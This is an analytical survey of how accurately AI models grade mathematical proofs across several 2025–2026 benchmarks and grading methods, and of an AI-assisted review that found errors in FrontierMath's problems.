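Such statements are also useful for testing graders. A false statement has no valid proof, so any approval is a false acceptance, even if nobody has located the error. The test can't measure false rejection, and a grader may do well on it by recognizing that the statement is false without finding what is wrong with the proof. But most wrong proofs in research are of statements that are true or undecided. *TCSAlgBench* adapted its instructions about false premises from BrokenMath, another test.

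### University proofs and the limits of a pass rate

*QEDBENCH* measures graders' error rates on easier material, using 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. Five models wrote proofs, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours scoring them from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.9 counted as a pass. Seven models then graded the same proofs using marking schemes revised by the experts, which gave them more help than they would have on an open problem.

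The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. We can calculate each grader's precision and any missing false rejection rates from that figure and the grader's pass rate and false acceptance rate.

| Grader | Proofs passed | False acceptance | False rejection | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 82% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% | 73% |

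DeepSeek-V3 had the pass rate closest to the experts', but it accepted two in five of the wrong proofs. It also rejected some correct proofs, which partly offset the effect of these errors on its pass rate. A pass rate that matches the experts' is therefore poor evidence that the individual verdicts are right.

Overall, 68% of the proofs were right, compared with 83% of those GPT-5.2 Pro approved. If only 10% of the proofs had been right and its error rates had stayed the same, about 21% of those it approved would have been right. Some of its false acceptances may reflect small differences in score, since an expert score of 0.75 counted as a fail and a grader's score of 0.9 counted as a pass.

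Graders were too generous in some subjects and too harsh in others. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's average score was 0.36 above the experts', while in complex analysis, Grok 4's was 0.15 below. *QEDBENCH* attributes the harshness to experts accepting standard steps that the models required to be written out. That is plausible, but such differences can also arise when a grader is equally reliable in both subjects.

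Suppose a grader gives only 0 or 1, accepts 40% of wrong proofs and rejects 10% of right ones. If 30% of the proofs in a subject are right, the average score it gives will be 0.25 too high. If 95% are right, the average will be about 0.08 too low, because there are few wrong proofs for it to accept. Solvers did badly in combinatorics, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only 27.3% of the problems, so at least part of the inflation there probably comes from the high share of wrong proofs.

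More detailed instructions made little difference to GPT-5.2 Pro's grading. One marking scheme allowed steps that an expert would take for granted, while another penalized students for using advanced theorems they had not derived. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the experts' scores under the first scheme and 0.67 under the second. The experts had used only the first scheme, so we would expect a larger drop if GPT-5.2 Pro had enforced the second strictly.

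Two weaker graders, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, tended to give higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting. The correlations were only about 0.16, so typesetting explains little of their leniency. Graders showed almost no tendency to give their own model family higher scores, after accounting for proof quality and grader strictness. This doesn't establish that related models make independent checks, because a grader could miss the same errors as a related model without giving it higher scores on average.

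### LemmaBench: lemmas from new papers

*LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) tests models on lemmas extracted from recent preprints, which covers current research without requiring new problems to be written. A lemma is a smaller result that a paper uses to prove its main theorem. It often depends on definitions several pages earlier, so a model collected these and added them to the statement. A check then removed lemmas that still lacked context. The solver wrote a proof in numbered steps, and a grader judged the whole proof.

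In the first batch, from September 2025, about 240 of the 376 extracted lemmas passed the check for missing context. Each solver graded its own proofs. Experts then reviewed 44 of the accepted proofs.

| Solver and grader | Own proofs accepted | Accepted proofs that experts confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.3% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.9% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 67% |

These precisions are surprisingly high for self-checks when few of the proofs were right. GPT-5 accepted 12.3% of its proofs, and 17% of those were wrong, so wrongly accepted proofs made up about 2% of the total. Even if half of the proofs it rejected were right, its false acceptance rate (the share of wrong proofs it accepted) would be only about 5%, far below the 38% that *QEDBENCH* found for GPT-5.2 Pro.

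The two figures may both be accurate. A failed proof of a lemma from current research may have an obvious gap that makes it easy to reject, whereas the wrong proofs in *QEDBENCH* were often nearly right. The marking standards also differed. In LemmaBench, the experts reviewed only about 10 to 20 of each model's proofs, so a single verdict would change a precision figure by 5 to 10 percentage points. They reviewed no rejected proofs, so the false rejection rate is unknown.

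The later batches, which experts have not checked, show how much the result depends on the grader. In April 2026, three models each tried to prove 120 lemmas, and each model graded all three sets of proofs.

| Solver | Accepted by GPT-5.5 | Accepted by DeepSeek-R1 | Accepted by Gemini 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 40.8% | 51.7% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 30.8% | 44.2% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.3% | 40.9% | 51.8% |

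GPT-5.5 accepted 49 of its own 120 proofs, and Gemini 3.1 accepted 79 of them. The two graders therefore disagreed about at least 30 proofs, so at least one of them gave 15 or more wrong verdicts. On Gemini's proofs, their acceptance counts differed by 46. Gemini was the only grader that accepted more of Gemini's proofs than of GPT-5.5's, but the difference was only four proofs, which is at most weak evidence of self-preference.

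Peyronnet and colleagues use the strictest grader for their headline results. They expect its precision to be at least as high as in the first batch because models have improved. A higher share of correct proofs would also raise precision, but better solvers may make errors that are harder to find. Only another expert review can show which effect is larger.

They also tried a stricter method, in which the grader judges each step and rejects the proof if any step fails. In February 2026, GPT-5 accepted 106 of its own proofs of 358 lemmas when it judged each proof as a whole, but only 55 when it judged them step by step. The researchers think this method is probably too strict, because the grader tends to reject proofs for imprecise wording that people would consider minor.

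Under this rule, a grader that wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, independently of one another, will reject about 40% of correct ten-step proofs and a larger share of longer ones. The method also can't catch an error that the grader doesn't recognize when it reaches the step.

### VerifierBench: 888 difficult verdicts

Kong and colleagues collected 888 model-written proofs for VerifierBench, the proof-grading part of AdvancedMathBench. The problems came from undergraduate courses, doctoral qualifying exams, textbooks and a college contest. Experts with doctoral-level training judged each proof and recorded where any errors occurred.

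The main score is called Balanced F1. An ordinary F1 score combines precision with the share of positive cases found, but this one is the harmonic mean of the grader's accuracy on right proofs, *a*, and on wrong proofs, *b*:

Balanced F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*).

A grader that accepts everything scores zero. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 65.1, from 78.1% accuracy on right proofs and 55.8% on wrong ones.

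For that score, the grader's verdict and its reasons both had to agree with the experts. Another model compared the reasons with the experts' notes, and its assessments matched human ones 96.7% of the time. If we count only the verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly rejected 70.6% of the wrong proofs. So it rejected about 15 of every 100 wrong proofs without an adequate explanation. GPT-5.5 had the best Balanced F1 for verdicts alone, at 76.0.

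The next table uses verdicts alone. Its last two columns show how much each verdict should change the odds that a proof is right.

| Grader | False acceptance | False rejection | Approval multiplies odds by | Rejection divides odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 26.7% | 21.1% | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.0% | 33.1% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% | 1.8 | 8.2 |
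| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% | 1.6 | 10.5 |

Claude Opus 4.8 passed most of the wrong proofs, so its approval was weak evidence that a proof was correct. Its rejections were the most informative in the table. A user could discard the proofs it rejected and lose few correct ones, but the rest would still need a stricter check.

These error rates are probably higher than they would be on an ordinary batch of proofs. Kong and colleagues kept proofs that one model had judged inconsistently across repeated readings, and removed those that were trivial to judge. VerifierBench therefore tests graders mainly on plausible proofs, which makes it a good guide to the cases where users most need help.

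Of 112 wrong proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted, 74 contained reasoning errors such as unjustified leaps, circular arguments, false claims or miscalculations. Another 25 had structural faults, such as an incomplete argument or a reference to the wrong earlier step.

Structural errors caused only 2 of GPT-5.5's 94 failures in the part of AdvancedMathBench where models write proofs, while 41 came from a wrong strategy or a misreading of the problem. So a model that avoids an error in its own proofs may still miss it in someone else's. But the two sets contain different mixes of errors, so we can't compare their percentages directly.

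### Fewer false acceptances, or more false rejections?

A developer can reduce false acceptance simply by making a grader reject more proofs, so we have to look at the rates of both false acceptance and false rejection to find out whether newer models judge proofs better.

In VerifierBench, GPT-5.5 had lower error rates than GPT-5.2. False acceptance fell from 35.0% to 26.7%, and false rejection from 33.1% to 21.1%. But two newer models from other developers, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accepted more wrong proofs than GPT-5.2 did.

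The result was different on 91 proofs of problems from the more advanced set, which draws mainly on doctoral exams. To count as correct, a rejection also had to give adequate reasons. GPT-5.5 missed fewer wrong proofs than GPT-5.2 (36% against 43%) but rejected more right ones (47% against 39%). So part of the improvement here was a shift from missing wrong proofs to rejecting right ones, although 91 proofs are too few to be sure.

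Across VerifierBench, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 correct proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict and treated a harmless omission, an equivalent formulation or a choice of notation as a serious error.

On the same 91 proofs, models that were better at writing proofs were better at catching wrong ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across 11 models. They tended to be less accurate on correct proofs, with a correlation of −0.49. These trends largely cancelled out, so skill at writing proofs was a weak predictor of the overall grading score.

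Kong and colleagues also trained their own grader, and their results show the difference between a shift in errors and a real improvement. They started from Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a much weaker grader, and tested each version on 94 proofs held out of training. The table again counts only verdicts.

| Version | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.4% | 23.9% |
| Trained with rewards for correct verdicts | 32.7% | 34.5% |
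| Trained with rewards for verdicts and reasons | 27.9% | 33.9% |
| With more difficult proofs marked by experts | 20.2% | 43.2% |
| With repaired proofs as examples of right ones | 23.0% | 18.6% |
| With eight readings, all of which must approve | 15.0% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh), for comparison | 20.0% | 36.8% |

Training on the extra expert-marked proofs made the grader stricter, because most of those proofs were incorrect. It caught more errors but rejected over 40% of correct proofs. The researchers then had models repair incorrect proofs using the experts' corrections, and added about 1,200 repaired proofs to the training data. This more than halved the false rejection rate, while the false acceptance rate rose by less than 3 percentage points.

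The eight readings lowered false acceptance only from 23% to 15%, far less than if the grader's mistakes had been independent from one reading to the next. Most of the wrong proofs that the grader accepted on a single reading must therefore contain errors that it misses nearly every time, so more readings by the same grader would probably lower the rate only a little further.

Even the 15% false acceptance rate applies only to proofs like those in the test. Kong and colleagues also used the final grader to score other models' proofs. On the advanced problems, it passed just 2.2% of the proofs by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. If it had accepted 15% of that model's wrong proofs, it would have passed close to 15% overall even if none of the proofs were right. Its false acceptance rate on these proofs must have been much lower, probably because a weak solver's errors are easier to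 see.

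## In May and June 2026, an AI review finds errors in FrontierMath itself

Tests of AI graders usually assume that the human verdict or human-written answer key is correct. In 2026 Epoch used models to look for mistakes in FrontierMath's problems and answers. The review led to more corrections than earlier human checks had suggested were needed.

### Early estimates of the error rate

At launch, an estimated 1 in 20 FrontierMath problems needed a correction. Besiroglu and colleagues compared this with the error rate of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They planned to lower FrontierMath's error rate through more expert review and larger rewards for people who reported errors.

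The "1 in 20" figure probably comes from a second review of 35 problems, which Glazer and colleagues (2024) describe in the benchmark's technical report. Two of the problems (5.7%) had wrong answers, six lacked a necessary assumption and two were too easy to guess. With so few problems, the true rate of wrong answers could have been anywhere from about 1% to 19%. If missing assumptions also count as errors, and no problem had both faults, the error rate in the sample was 8 in 35, or 23%.

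Epoch later assumed a low error rate when it estimated how much of the benchmark was too hard for the models of the time. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* explains that Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems but assumed 10% to be cautious. If 70% of the problems were within reach and 10% were faulty, the other 20% were likely out of reach. At the error rate Epoch reported in 2026, faulty problems could have accounted for the entire 30% that seemed unreachable.

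### From a third of the problems to 42%

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after a thorough human review.

Version 2 followed on 12 June. The table shows the changes that Epoch AI lists, with the share of problems affected.

| | Version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Version 2 | Share corrected or removed |
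|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

Epoch removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4, but only 5 of the 128 in the lower tiers. Research-level problems may be harder to repair, since finding the right answer can take new research.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". Epoch's announcements don't name the models that did the review, explain how people checked the flags, give the number of incorrect flags, or break the errors down by type.

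*FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, a commentary by abvx, gives the only account of the error types. It reports that many were lost signs, off-by-one counts, or correct ideas implemented in faulty checking code, and that GPT-5.5 helped find many of the errors. The account is weak evidence because it gives no source for either claim.

Epoch's totals show that the May flags were not the full list. The flags covered about a third of the 350 problems, or about 117, and version 2 changed 147. Even if every flag from May was valid, about 30 of the changed problems were not among them. If human reviewers found these 30, the models had missed at least a fifth of the errors now known. But the totals don't give a miss rate, because the AI review was still under way in May and may have found these problems later, or Epoch may have corrected some problems whose errors were not fatal.

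### How the corrections changed the scores

Epoch AI reports that all scores rose and that the ranking of models stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 led on version 2, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

We would expect scores to rise, because a wrong answer key usually causes right answers to be marked wrong. If right answers earned no points on the 128 faulty problems in Tiers 1–3, a perfect solver would have scored only about 57% on version 1. The 50% that Epoch AI reported for GPT-5.4 Pro would then have been about 87% of the available points. The actual maximum was probably higher, since some corrections may have clarified a problem without changing its answer.

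Epoch's announcements don't include a table of old and new scores. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), by Digital Applied, a consultancy that sells model evaluations, compares two systems' Tier 4 scores using figures from secondary sources. The problem counts below are calculated from the percentages.

| System | Version 1 | Problems solved, of 48 | Version 2 | Problems solved, of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
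| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 35.4% | 17 | 72.5% | about 30 |
| Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% | 23 | 75.6% | 31 |

Digital Applied attributes most of GPT-5.5's increase to the corrections. For that to be true, GPT-5.5 must have done very well on the corrected problems. It had solved 17 problems before, and Epoch corrected 12. If its results on the unchanged problems stayed the same, it could now have solved at most 29 of 41, or 71%, and only by solving all 12 corrected problems but just 17 of the 29 unchanged ones. If it had solved the corrected problems at that same 17-in-29 rate, its new score would have been about 59%.

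Chance or changes in the test settings may explain some of the difference. The new score has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives a slightly higher score for GPT-5.5, about 75%. The review may also have been best at finding errors in problems that GPT-5.5 could already solve. That would be likely if GPT-5.5 took part and flagged problems where its own answer differed from the key.

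The corrections can more easily explain the co-mathematician's increase. It could have solved the same 23 problems as before and 8 of the 12 corrected ones. But its first test did not have the computing limits that applied to other models, so the two scores may not be comparable.

Digital Applied also suggests that the rankings held because the errors affected all models proportionally. If so, correcting the errors should have widened the gaps between models. For these two systems, the gap instead narrowed from about 13 points to 3. Two uncertain comparisons aren't enough to show that the corrections helped some models more than others, but this remains possible even though the rankings stayed similar.

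### Errors that a model-led review could miss

The corrections are strong evidence that models can find specific errors that people then confirm, but they don't show how many errors remain. There is also reason to think that a review led by models would miss one kind of error. This is an inference, since Epoch has not described its procedure in enough detail to show whether the review missed errors of that kind.

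Suppose a model attempts every problem and flags those where its answer differs from the key. The review will miss a wrong key whenever the model gives the same wrong answer. For example, a benchmark might have 100 problems, 10 of them with wrong keys. The model solves 72 of the 90 problems with correct keys, and does the following on the other 10.

| Model's answer | Problems | Points before the review | Flagged? | Points after the review |
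|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 6 | 0 | Yes | 6 |
| Wrong, and the same as the key | 2 | 2 | No | 2 |
| Wrong, but different from the key | 2 | 0 | Yes | 0 |

The review raises the model's score from 74 to 80, although the model has solved only 78 problems. No correction lowers the score, because the model never flags an answer key that matches its own answer.

A rise in scores does not prove that this has happened. In the example, a review that found every wrong key would also have raised the score, from 74 to 78. How often a correction took away a point that a model had earned would be more useful to know, but Epoch has not published that figure. Using several models should help, since a key that matches one model's answer may differ from another's. However, models from different developers also share errors, so some wrong keys could match all their answers.

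People confirmed the errors, which protects the benchmark against bad corrections. In the example, the model also flags the 18 problems where its own answer is wrong and the key is correct, and competent reviewers would reject those flags. But confirming flags can't find errors in problems that no model flagged. Epoch's thorough human review may have included those problems too. If experts reread them without seeing the models' answers, they could have found errors that the models shared.

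Another reason to think such errors are few is that a problem's author and a model are unlikely to reach the same large wrong number unless they share a false assumption.

A review can also find errors without comparing answers. Each problem's author submitted a detailed solution and, where needed, a program to check answers. A model could find a lost sign by reading these, even if it couldn't solve the problem itself.

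The ranking on version 2 is some evidence against a large bias towards the reviewing model. If GPT-5.5 helped find the errors, it did not gain enough to overtake Claude Fable 5 on Tier 4. The ranking is not evidence against mistakes that models from both developers share.

Epoch could estimate the number of remaining errors by asking experts to check a random sample of the 203 problems that version 2 left unchanged. If they checked 50 and found no errors, the error rate among all 203 would probably be below 6%, or about 12 problems. The experts would need to solve the problems themselves before seeing any model's answer, so that they didn't repeat its mistake.

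### Omni-MATH-2: people check the problems, then the graders

*Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) describes a human-led audit and revision of Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems on which leading models scored around 85%. A mathematician with doctoral-level training checked every problem twice for missing information and for questions that a grader could not mark against a single answer. GPT-5.1 helped find some of the missing material.

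The researchers edited 647 problems, or 14.6%. They also tagged 247 as unsuitable for ordinary answer matching. Of these, 115 asked for a proof, 61 involved an image, 54 asked for an estimate and 25 had faults serious enough to justify deletion. Some problems had more than one tag.

These faults could lead a grader to mark a good response wrong. One problem was to find the perimeter of a figure that was missing from the dataset. GPT-5 asked for the figure, and the grader marked this wrong because the answer in the key was 23. On another problem, GPT-5 gave an estimate that would have earned 18.44 out of 20 points under the contest's rules but got no credit because it didn't match the exact answer.

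The 14.6% is not directly comparable with FrontierMath's 42% because it includes typesetting repairs and because the audit did not systematically check whether the reference answers were right.

Ballon and colleagues then gave the 4,181 untagged problems to five models and had two AI graders, Omni-Judge (the dataset's original grader) and GPT-5 mini, compare the answers with the key. The two graders ranked the models differently, with Gemini 3 Pro first under GPT-5 mini but not under Omni-Judge. The graders' scores for a model differed by as much as 12 percentage points on the hardest problems.

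The two graders disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements and found that 14 involved errors in the dataset. Leaving those aside, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the cases, mostly because it misjudged whether two answers were equivalent. In one case, the answers differed only in how far a fraction was simplified.

Omni-Judge's 96.4% error rate applies only to cases where the two graders disagreed. On GPT-5's answers they disagreed about 8% of the time, so the sample suggests that Omni-Judge was wrong on roughly 7% of all GPT-5's answers, plus any cases where both graders made the same mistake. That is enough to distort a comparison between models that score around 85%. FrontierMath avoids most mistakes of this kind by having a program compare the answers.

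The 14 dataset errors are more relevant to FrontierMath. Eleven were wrong or incomplete reference answers and three were badly posed problems. A mathematician had missed all of them in two readings. The ambiguity in the badly posed problems became clear only when someone tried to solve them. Solving a problem can reveal faults that a reader would miss, and models can attempt hundreds of problems much faster than specialists can, which may help explain why an AI review found so many errors in FrontierMath.

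One of the incomplete answers was for a problem about pairs of positive integers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The key listed only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), but (9, 2) also works, because 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 divides 9² + 2² = 85. GPT-5 gave the complete answer, all positive pairs with *m*² + *n*² = 5(*mn* − 1). Omni-Judge accepted it, but GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because it was instructed to treat the key as correct. Being better at mathematics would not prevent this error in a grader that follows such instructions.

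The mathematicians found these errors by looking at disagreements, so, like the review in the example above, they could have missed errors shared by the answer key and the model's answer. If GPT-5 had given the same incomplete list as the key, both graders would probably have accepted it and nobody would have looked again.

The human checks were also not fully independent of the models. To settle some difficult cases, the mathematicians consulted a group of models that included GPT-5, whose answers they were checking. An expert who relies on a model's argument may accept a mistake in it. Epoch has not said whether its human reviewers had similar help.

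### Checking published papers

Published papers have no answer key, so a model has to find errors in the argument itself. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen papers in his research areas. The AI flagged mistakes in five of them, and he confirmed all five himself.

One of the papers was his own, published in 2023. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol reported that the proof of Theorem 17 described the kernels of certain transformations incorrectly, but that the theorem still seemed to hold. His co-author had pointed out the same problem a few months earlier, so the case was a small test of whether the model could find a known error, as well as whether the error it reported was real. In some of the other papers, the AI found counterexamples to the theorems as stated.

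All five flags were valid, which is encouraging, but five is too few to show that false flags are rare. A model whose flags were valid only 55% of the time would still get five out of five right about 5% of the time. Castillo-Ramirez also doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the papers it didn't flag, so he doesn't treat the absence of a flag as evidence that a paper is correct.

He argues that the checks are still worthwhile because they take little effort. If a model outputs an argument that a lemma fails for *n* = 2, a mathematician can check it in a few minutes, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. He suggests that journals offer an AI check when authors submit a paper, and that referees examine any specific objections in the results.

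## From May to October 2026, graders are made to name a specific error

A specific objection is often much easier to check than a whole proof. Castillo-Ramirez made this point about mathematicians, and in 2026 several groups built AI graders on the assumption that it also holds for models. They had the grader look for a definite flaw, or try to justify every step and see where it failed, instead of asking it whether the proof was correct.

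### Combining repeated readings

The simplest way to make a grader search harder is to have it read the proof several times and combine the verdicts. A majority vote rejects a proof if more than half of the readings reject it, while pessimistic voting rejects it if any reading does. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) builds three procedures on the pessimistic rule, each reviewing the proof from several perspectives. DeepSeekMath-V2 used much the same rule, requiring a proof to pass all 64 readings.

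Pessimistic voting catches more errors, but a single mistaken objection is enough to reject a correct solution. Nie and colleagues tried the rule with 16 readings by gpt-oss-120b. On two of their three test sets, the rule rejected more than 10% of the correct solutions every time they resampled the readings.

### Splitting a proof into blocks

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) make the proof easier to check before grading it, in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*. They wanted to keep two advantages of a Lean proof: every statement has one precise meaning, and a program can check each lemma separately. A pseudo-formal proof is written in ordinary language but divided into self-contained blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. It also records which blocks rely on which others, so circular reasoning is visible.

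The procedure has four steps:

1. A model rewrites the proof as blocks. It can then compare the new version with the original and correct any discrepancies.
2. The model checks each block separately, assuming that the blocks it relies on are correct.
3. In another call, the model reads all the objections and decides which ones matter, given how strict the user wants to be.
4. The whole procedure runs several times, and the proof passes only if every run accepts it.

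In one olympiad solution, an early proposition established that a set *S* cannot contain both *d* and −*d*. A later lemma treated this as meaning that all nonzero elements of *S* have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The two statements were far apart in the original solution, but the block for the lemma listed the proposition among its premises, and the grader detected the difference.

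Models tend to do worse at a task as their input gets longer, which is another reason to use blocks. In the tests, the model did not need more text per block for longer proofs.

The main risk is that rewriting changes the proof. The model may fill a gap in the author's argument without flagging it, so that the grader checks a better proof than the one the author wrote. The model may also introduce an error. Comparing the two versions reduces this risk, but the same model makes the comparison.

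On Hard2Verify, Barkallah and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini for both their block method and an ordinary grader that read the whole solution. After eight runs, both had found around 90% of the wrong steps, but the block method had mistakenly flagged 28% fewer correct steps. Some of the improvement came from the rewriting alone, since GPT-5.4 mini also beat the ordinary grader when it read the whole rewritten proof in one call.

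### Papers that their authors later corrected

Barkallah and colleagues also tested the method on research papers. They searched for mathematics papers from 2023 to 2025 whose authors had posted a new version with a comment about a faulty lemma, theorem or proposition. They checked the candidates by hand until they had 100 papers with 109 known errors. In one of these papers, the author wrote that the proof of Lemma 5 was wrong and that he no longer knew whether the main result was true.

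The grader received the faulty version as a PDF and had to list where it found errors. The block method found more of the known errors than the ordinary grader, but both still missed roughly 40% after eight runs. Both also flagged several places per paper that matched no known error.

These unmatched flags give only an upper bound on false alarms, because the benchmark contains only the errors that authors disclosed. Suppose a grader flags five places in a paper. One flag matches the author's correction, two identify real errors that the author never noticed, and two are wrong. The benchmark would count four false alarms instead of two. Specialists would have to examine the unmatched flags to find the real number.

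The measured share of known errors that graders find may also be too high, because a flag counts as a match if it points to the right place. If the known error is in Lemma 5, a grader gets credit for objecting to that lemma even if its reason is wrong.

A smaller test also required graders to give the right reason. It used 16 solutions, 13 flawed and 3 correct, that the referees had agreed on in First Proof's second round. With GPT-5.5 as the grader, a single run of the block method found 66% of the 24 errors described in the referees' reports, and the ordinary grader found 54%. Just over three-quarters of each method's objections matched an error in the reports. With more runs, the block method found 71% of the errors, but the ordinary grader barely improved.

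The difference between 66% and 54% is only about three errors, and three correct proofs are too few to measure false rejection. Barkallah and colleagues treat the referees' list of errors as complete, so they count any other objection as false. That assumption is more reasonable here than for the corrected papers, but referees can miss errors too.

### Requiring a justification for every step

Sun's grader splits a solution into small steps and treats each step as unproven until it can write out a more detailed version of the same argument. The grader must also separate what the solution proves from what it takes from the literature, and give a proof or a precise source for any outside theorem. This should catch an invented citation like the one in ChatGPT's attempt at Guth's problem.

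The grader may call a step flawed only if it can identify a definite fault, such as a false statement or a theorem that doesn't apply. It then rechecks the fault to make sure it isn't just a quibble about wording. The proof passes only if the grader has verified every step. If five attempts in a row make no progress, the proof fails, so a rejection doesn't always come with a specific error.

Sun tested this on 21 solutions to First Proof's first-round questions, 11 valid and 10 invalid. A grader got credit for rejecting an invalid proof only if it also located the error. The table shows averages over three trials.

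| Grader | Valid proofs passed, of 11 | Invalid proofs rejected, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.3 | 8 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 |
| Sun's step-level grader | 8 | 10 |

The step-level grader found the flaw in each of the 10 invalid proofs. The other three graders had all accepted one of these, a proof by Google's agent Aletheia.

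The three valid proofs that the grader rejected relied on unstated conventions. In one, specialists would assume that a certain group consists of matrices, because groups of that kind normally do in their field. The general definition doesn't guarantee this, and the grader did not accept the assumption. It accepted the proof after Sun provided the reference solution and the problem's initial conditions.

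Twenty-one proofs are too few to estimate the grader's error rates precisely. Even if the grader accepted a quarter of all invalid proofs, it would still reject 10 out of 10 about 6% of the time. Three rejections among 11 valid proofs are compatible with a false rejection rate from about 6% to 61%. Grading each proof three times shows that the verdicts are stable, but it doesn't enlarge the sample.

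The comparison with the sentence-by-sentence grader is even less conclusive. Both graders judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, and their counts differed by one proof in each column. Sun also chose most of the invalid proofs because First Proof's organizers had described unambiguous failures in them, so the set may contain few subtle errors.

The solutions had also been public for months. Sun discarded any run whose logs showed that the grader had seen First Proof material, but this check can't detect what a model learned in training. When he asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps", it graded all 21 correctly with no special procedure. He suspects that it had learned from discussions of the problems. Asking for flaws may also be a better prompt than asking whether a proof is correct, and this test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

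### OSVerify: propose an error, then check it

Nie and colleagues start from the opposite concern. Correct solutions to hard problems are rare, so rejecting one may mean losing a discovery. They set a limit on false rejections and try to reject as many wrong solutions as possible within it. They call this one-sided verification, and their grader OSVerify.

OSVerify separates finding possible errors from deciding whether they are real. Its first component, the proposer, reads the whole solution, then splits it into two parts and usually splits each of those again, giving up to seven overlapping pieces, including the whole. For each piece, the model receives the full problem and solution but concentrates on that piece and lists any errors it suspects. Reading the whole solution may reveal that it answers the wrong question, while focusing on a smaller part may reveal a missing case.

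The second part, the validator, considers one proposed error at a time. It gives one of three verdicts:

- **Not real:** the objection is mistaken.
- **Minor:** the error exists, but the solution survives it. A typo or some omitted routine algebra would belong here.
- **Substantial:** the error invalidates the solution.

The validator judges each proposed error 16 times. The solution's score is the largest number of "substantial" votes that any one error receives, and OSVerify rejects the solution if this score reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose the proposer raises three errors, which get 1, 4 and 15 votes. If the threshold is 14, the third error is enough to reject the solution. Without it, the solution would pass despite the other two.

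Making graders name a specific error works only if a model judges specific objections better than whole solutions, and Nie and colleagues tested that with gpt-oss-120b. They measured how often it ranked a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, where guessing would give 50%. It did so 68% of the time for whole solutions to research problems and 90% of the time for proposed errors. But the correct labels for the proposed errors came from GPT-6 Astra rather than experts. Since gpt-oss-120b is also an OpenAI model, some of that 90% could reflect mistakes the two models share.

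### Results against repeated voting

The tests used three sets of solutions:

- Putnam100 has 50 right and 58 wrong solutions to problems from the Putnam contest.
- Hard2Verify has 37 right and 163 wrong solutions in the researchers' revised version.
- FirstProof-Eval has 35 right and 59 wrong solutions to the 20 problems from First Proof's two rounds.

The researchers revised Hard2Verify because they found that 5 of the 42 solutions labelled as right were wrong. One wrong solution was about a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. It claimed that every cut must run all the way across the large rectangle. But if we cut a square in half horizontally and then cut only the lower half vertically, the vertical cut stops in the middle and no three rectangles share a corner. The original experts missed this error.

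For comparison, Nie and colleagues had the same model read each whole solution 16 times. They rejected a solution if the number of votes to reject it reached a threshold, which they could set above or below a majority. The table shows how many wrong solutions each method accepted when it was allowed to reject at most 5% of the right ones.

| Model and method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
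|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, voting | 61.6% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify | 29.6% | 15.3% | 42.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify with trained validator | 10.4% | 16.8% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, voting | 41.9% | 17.1% | 57.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, OSVerify | 17.1% | 14.3% | 40.0% |

With gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify accepted 46% fewer wrong solutions than voting, on average over the three sets. Training the validator to recognize substantial errors increased the reduction to 57%. The improvement was smallest for GPT-5 mini on Hard2Verify, where voting already worked fairly well.

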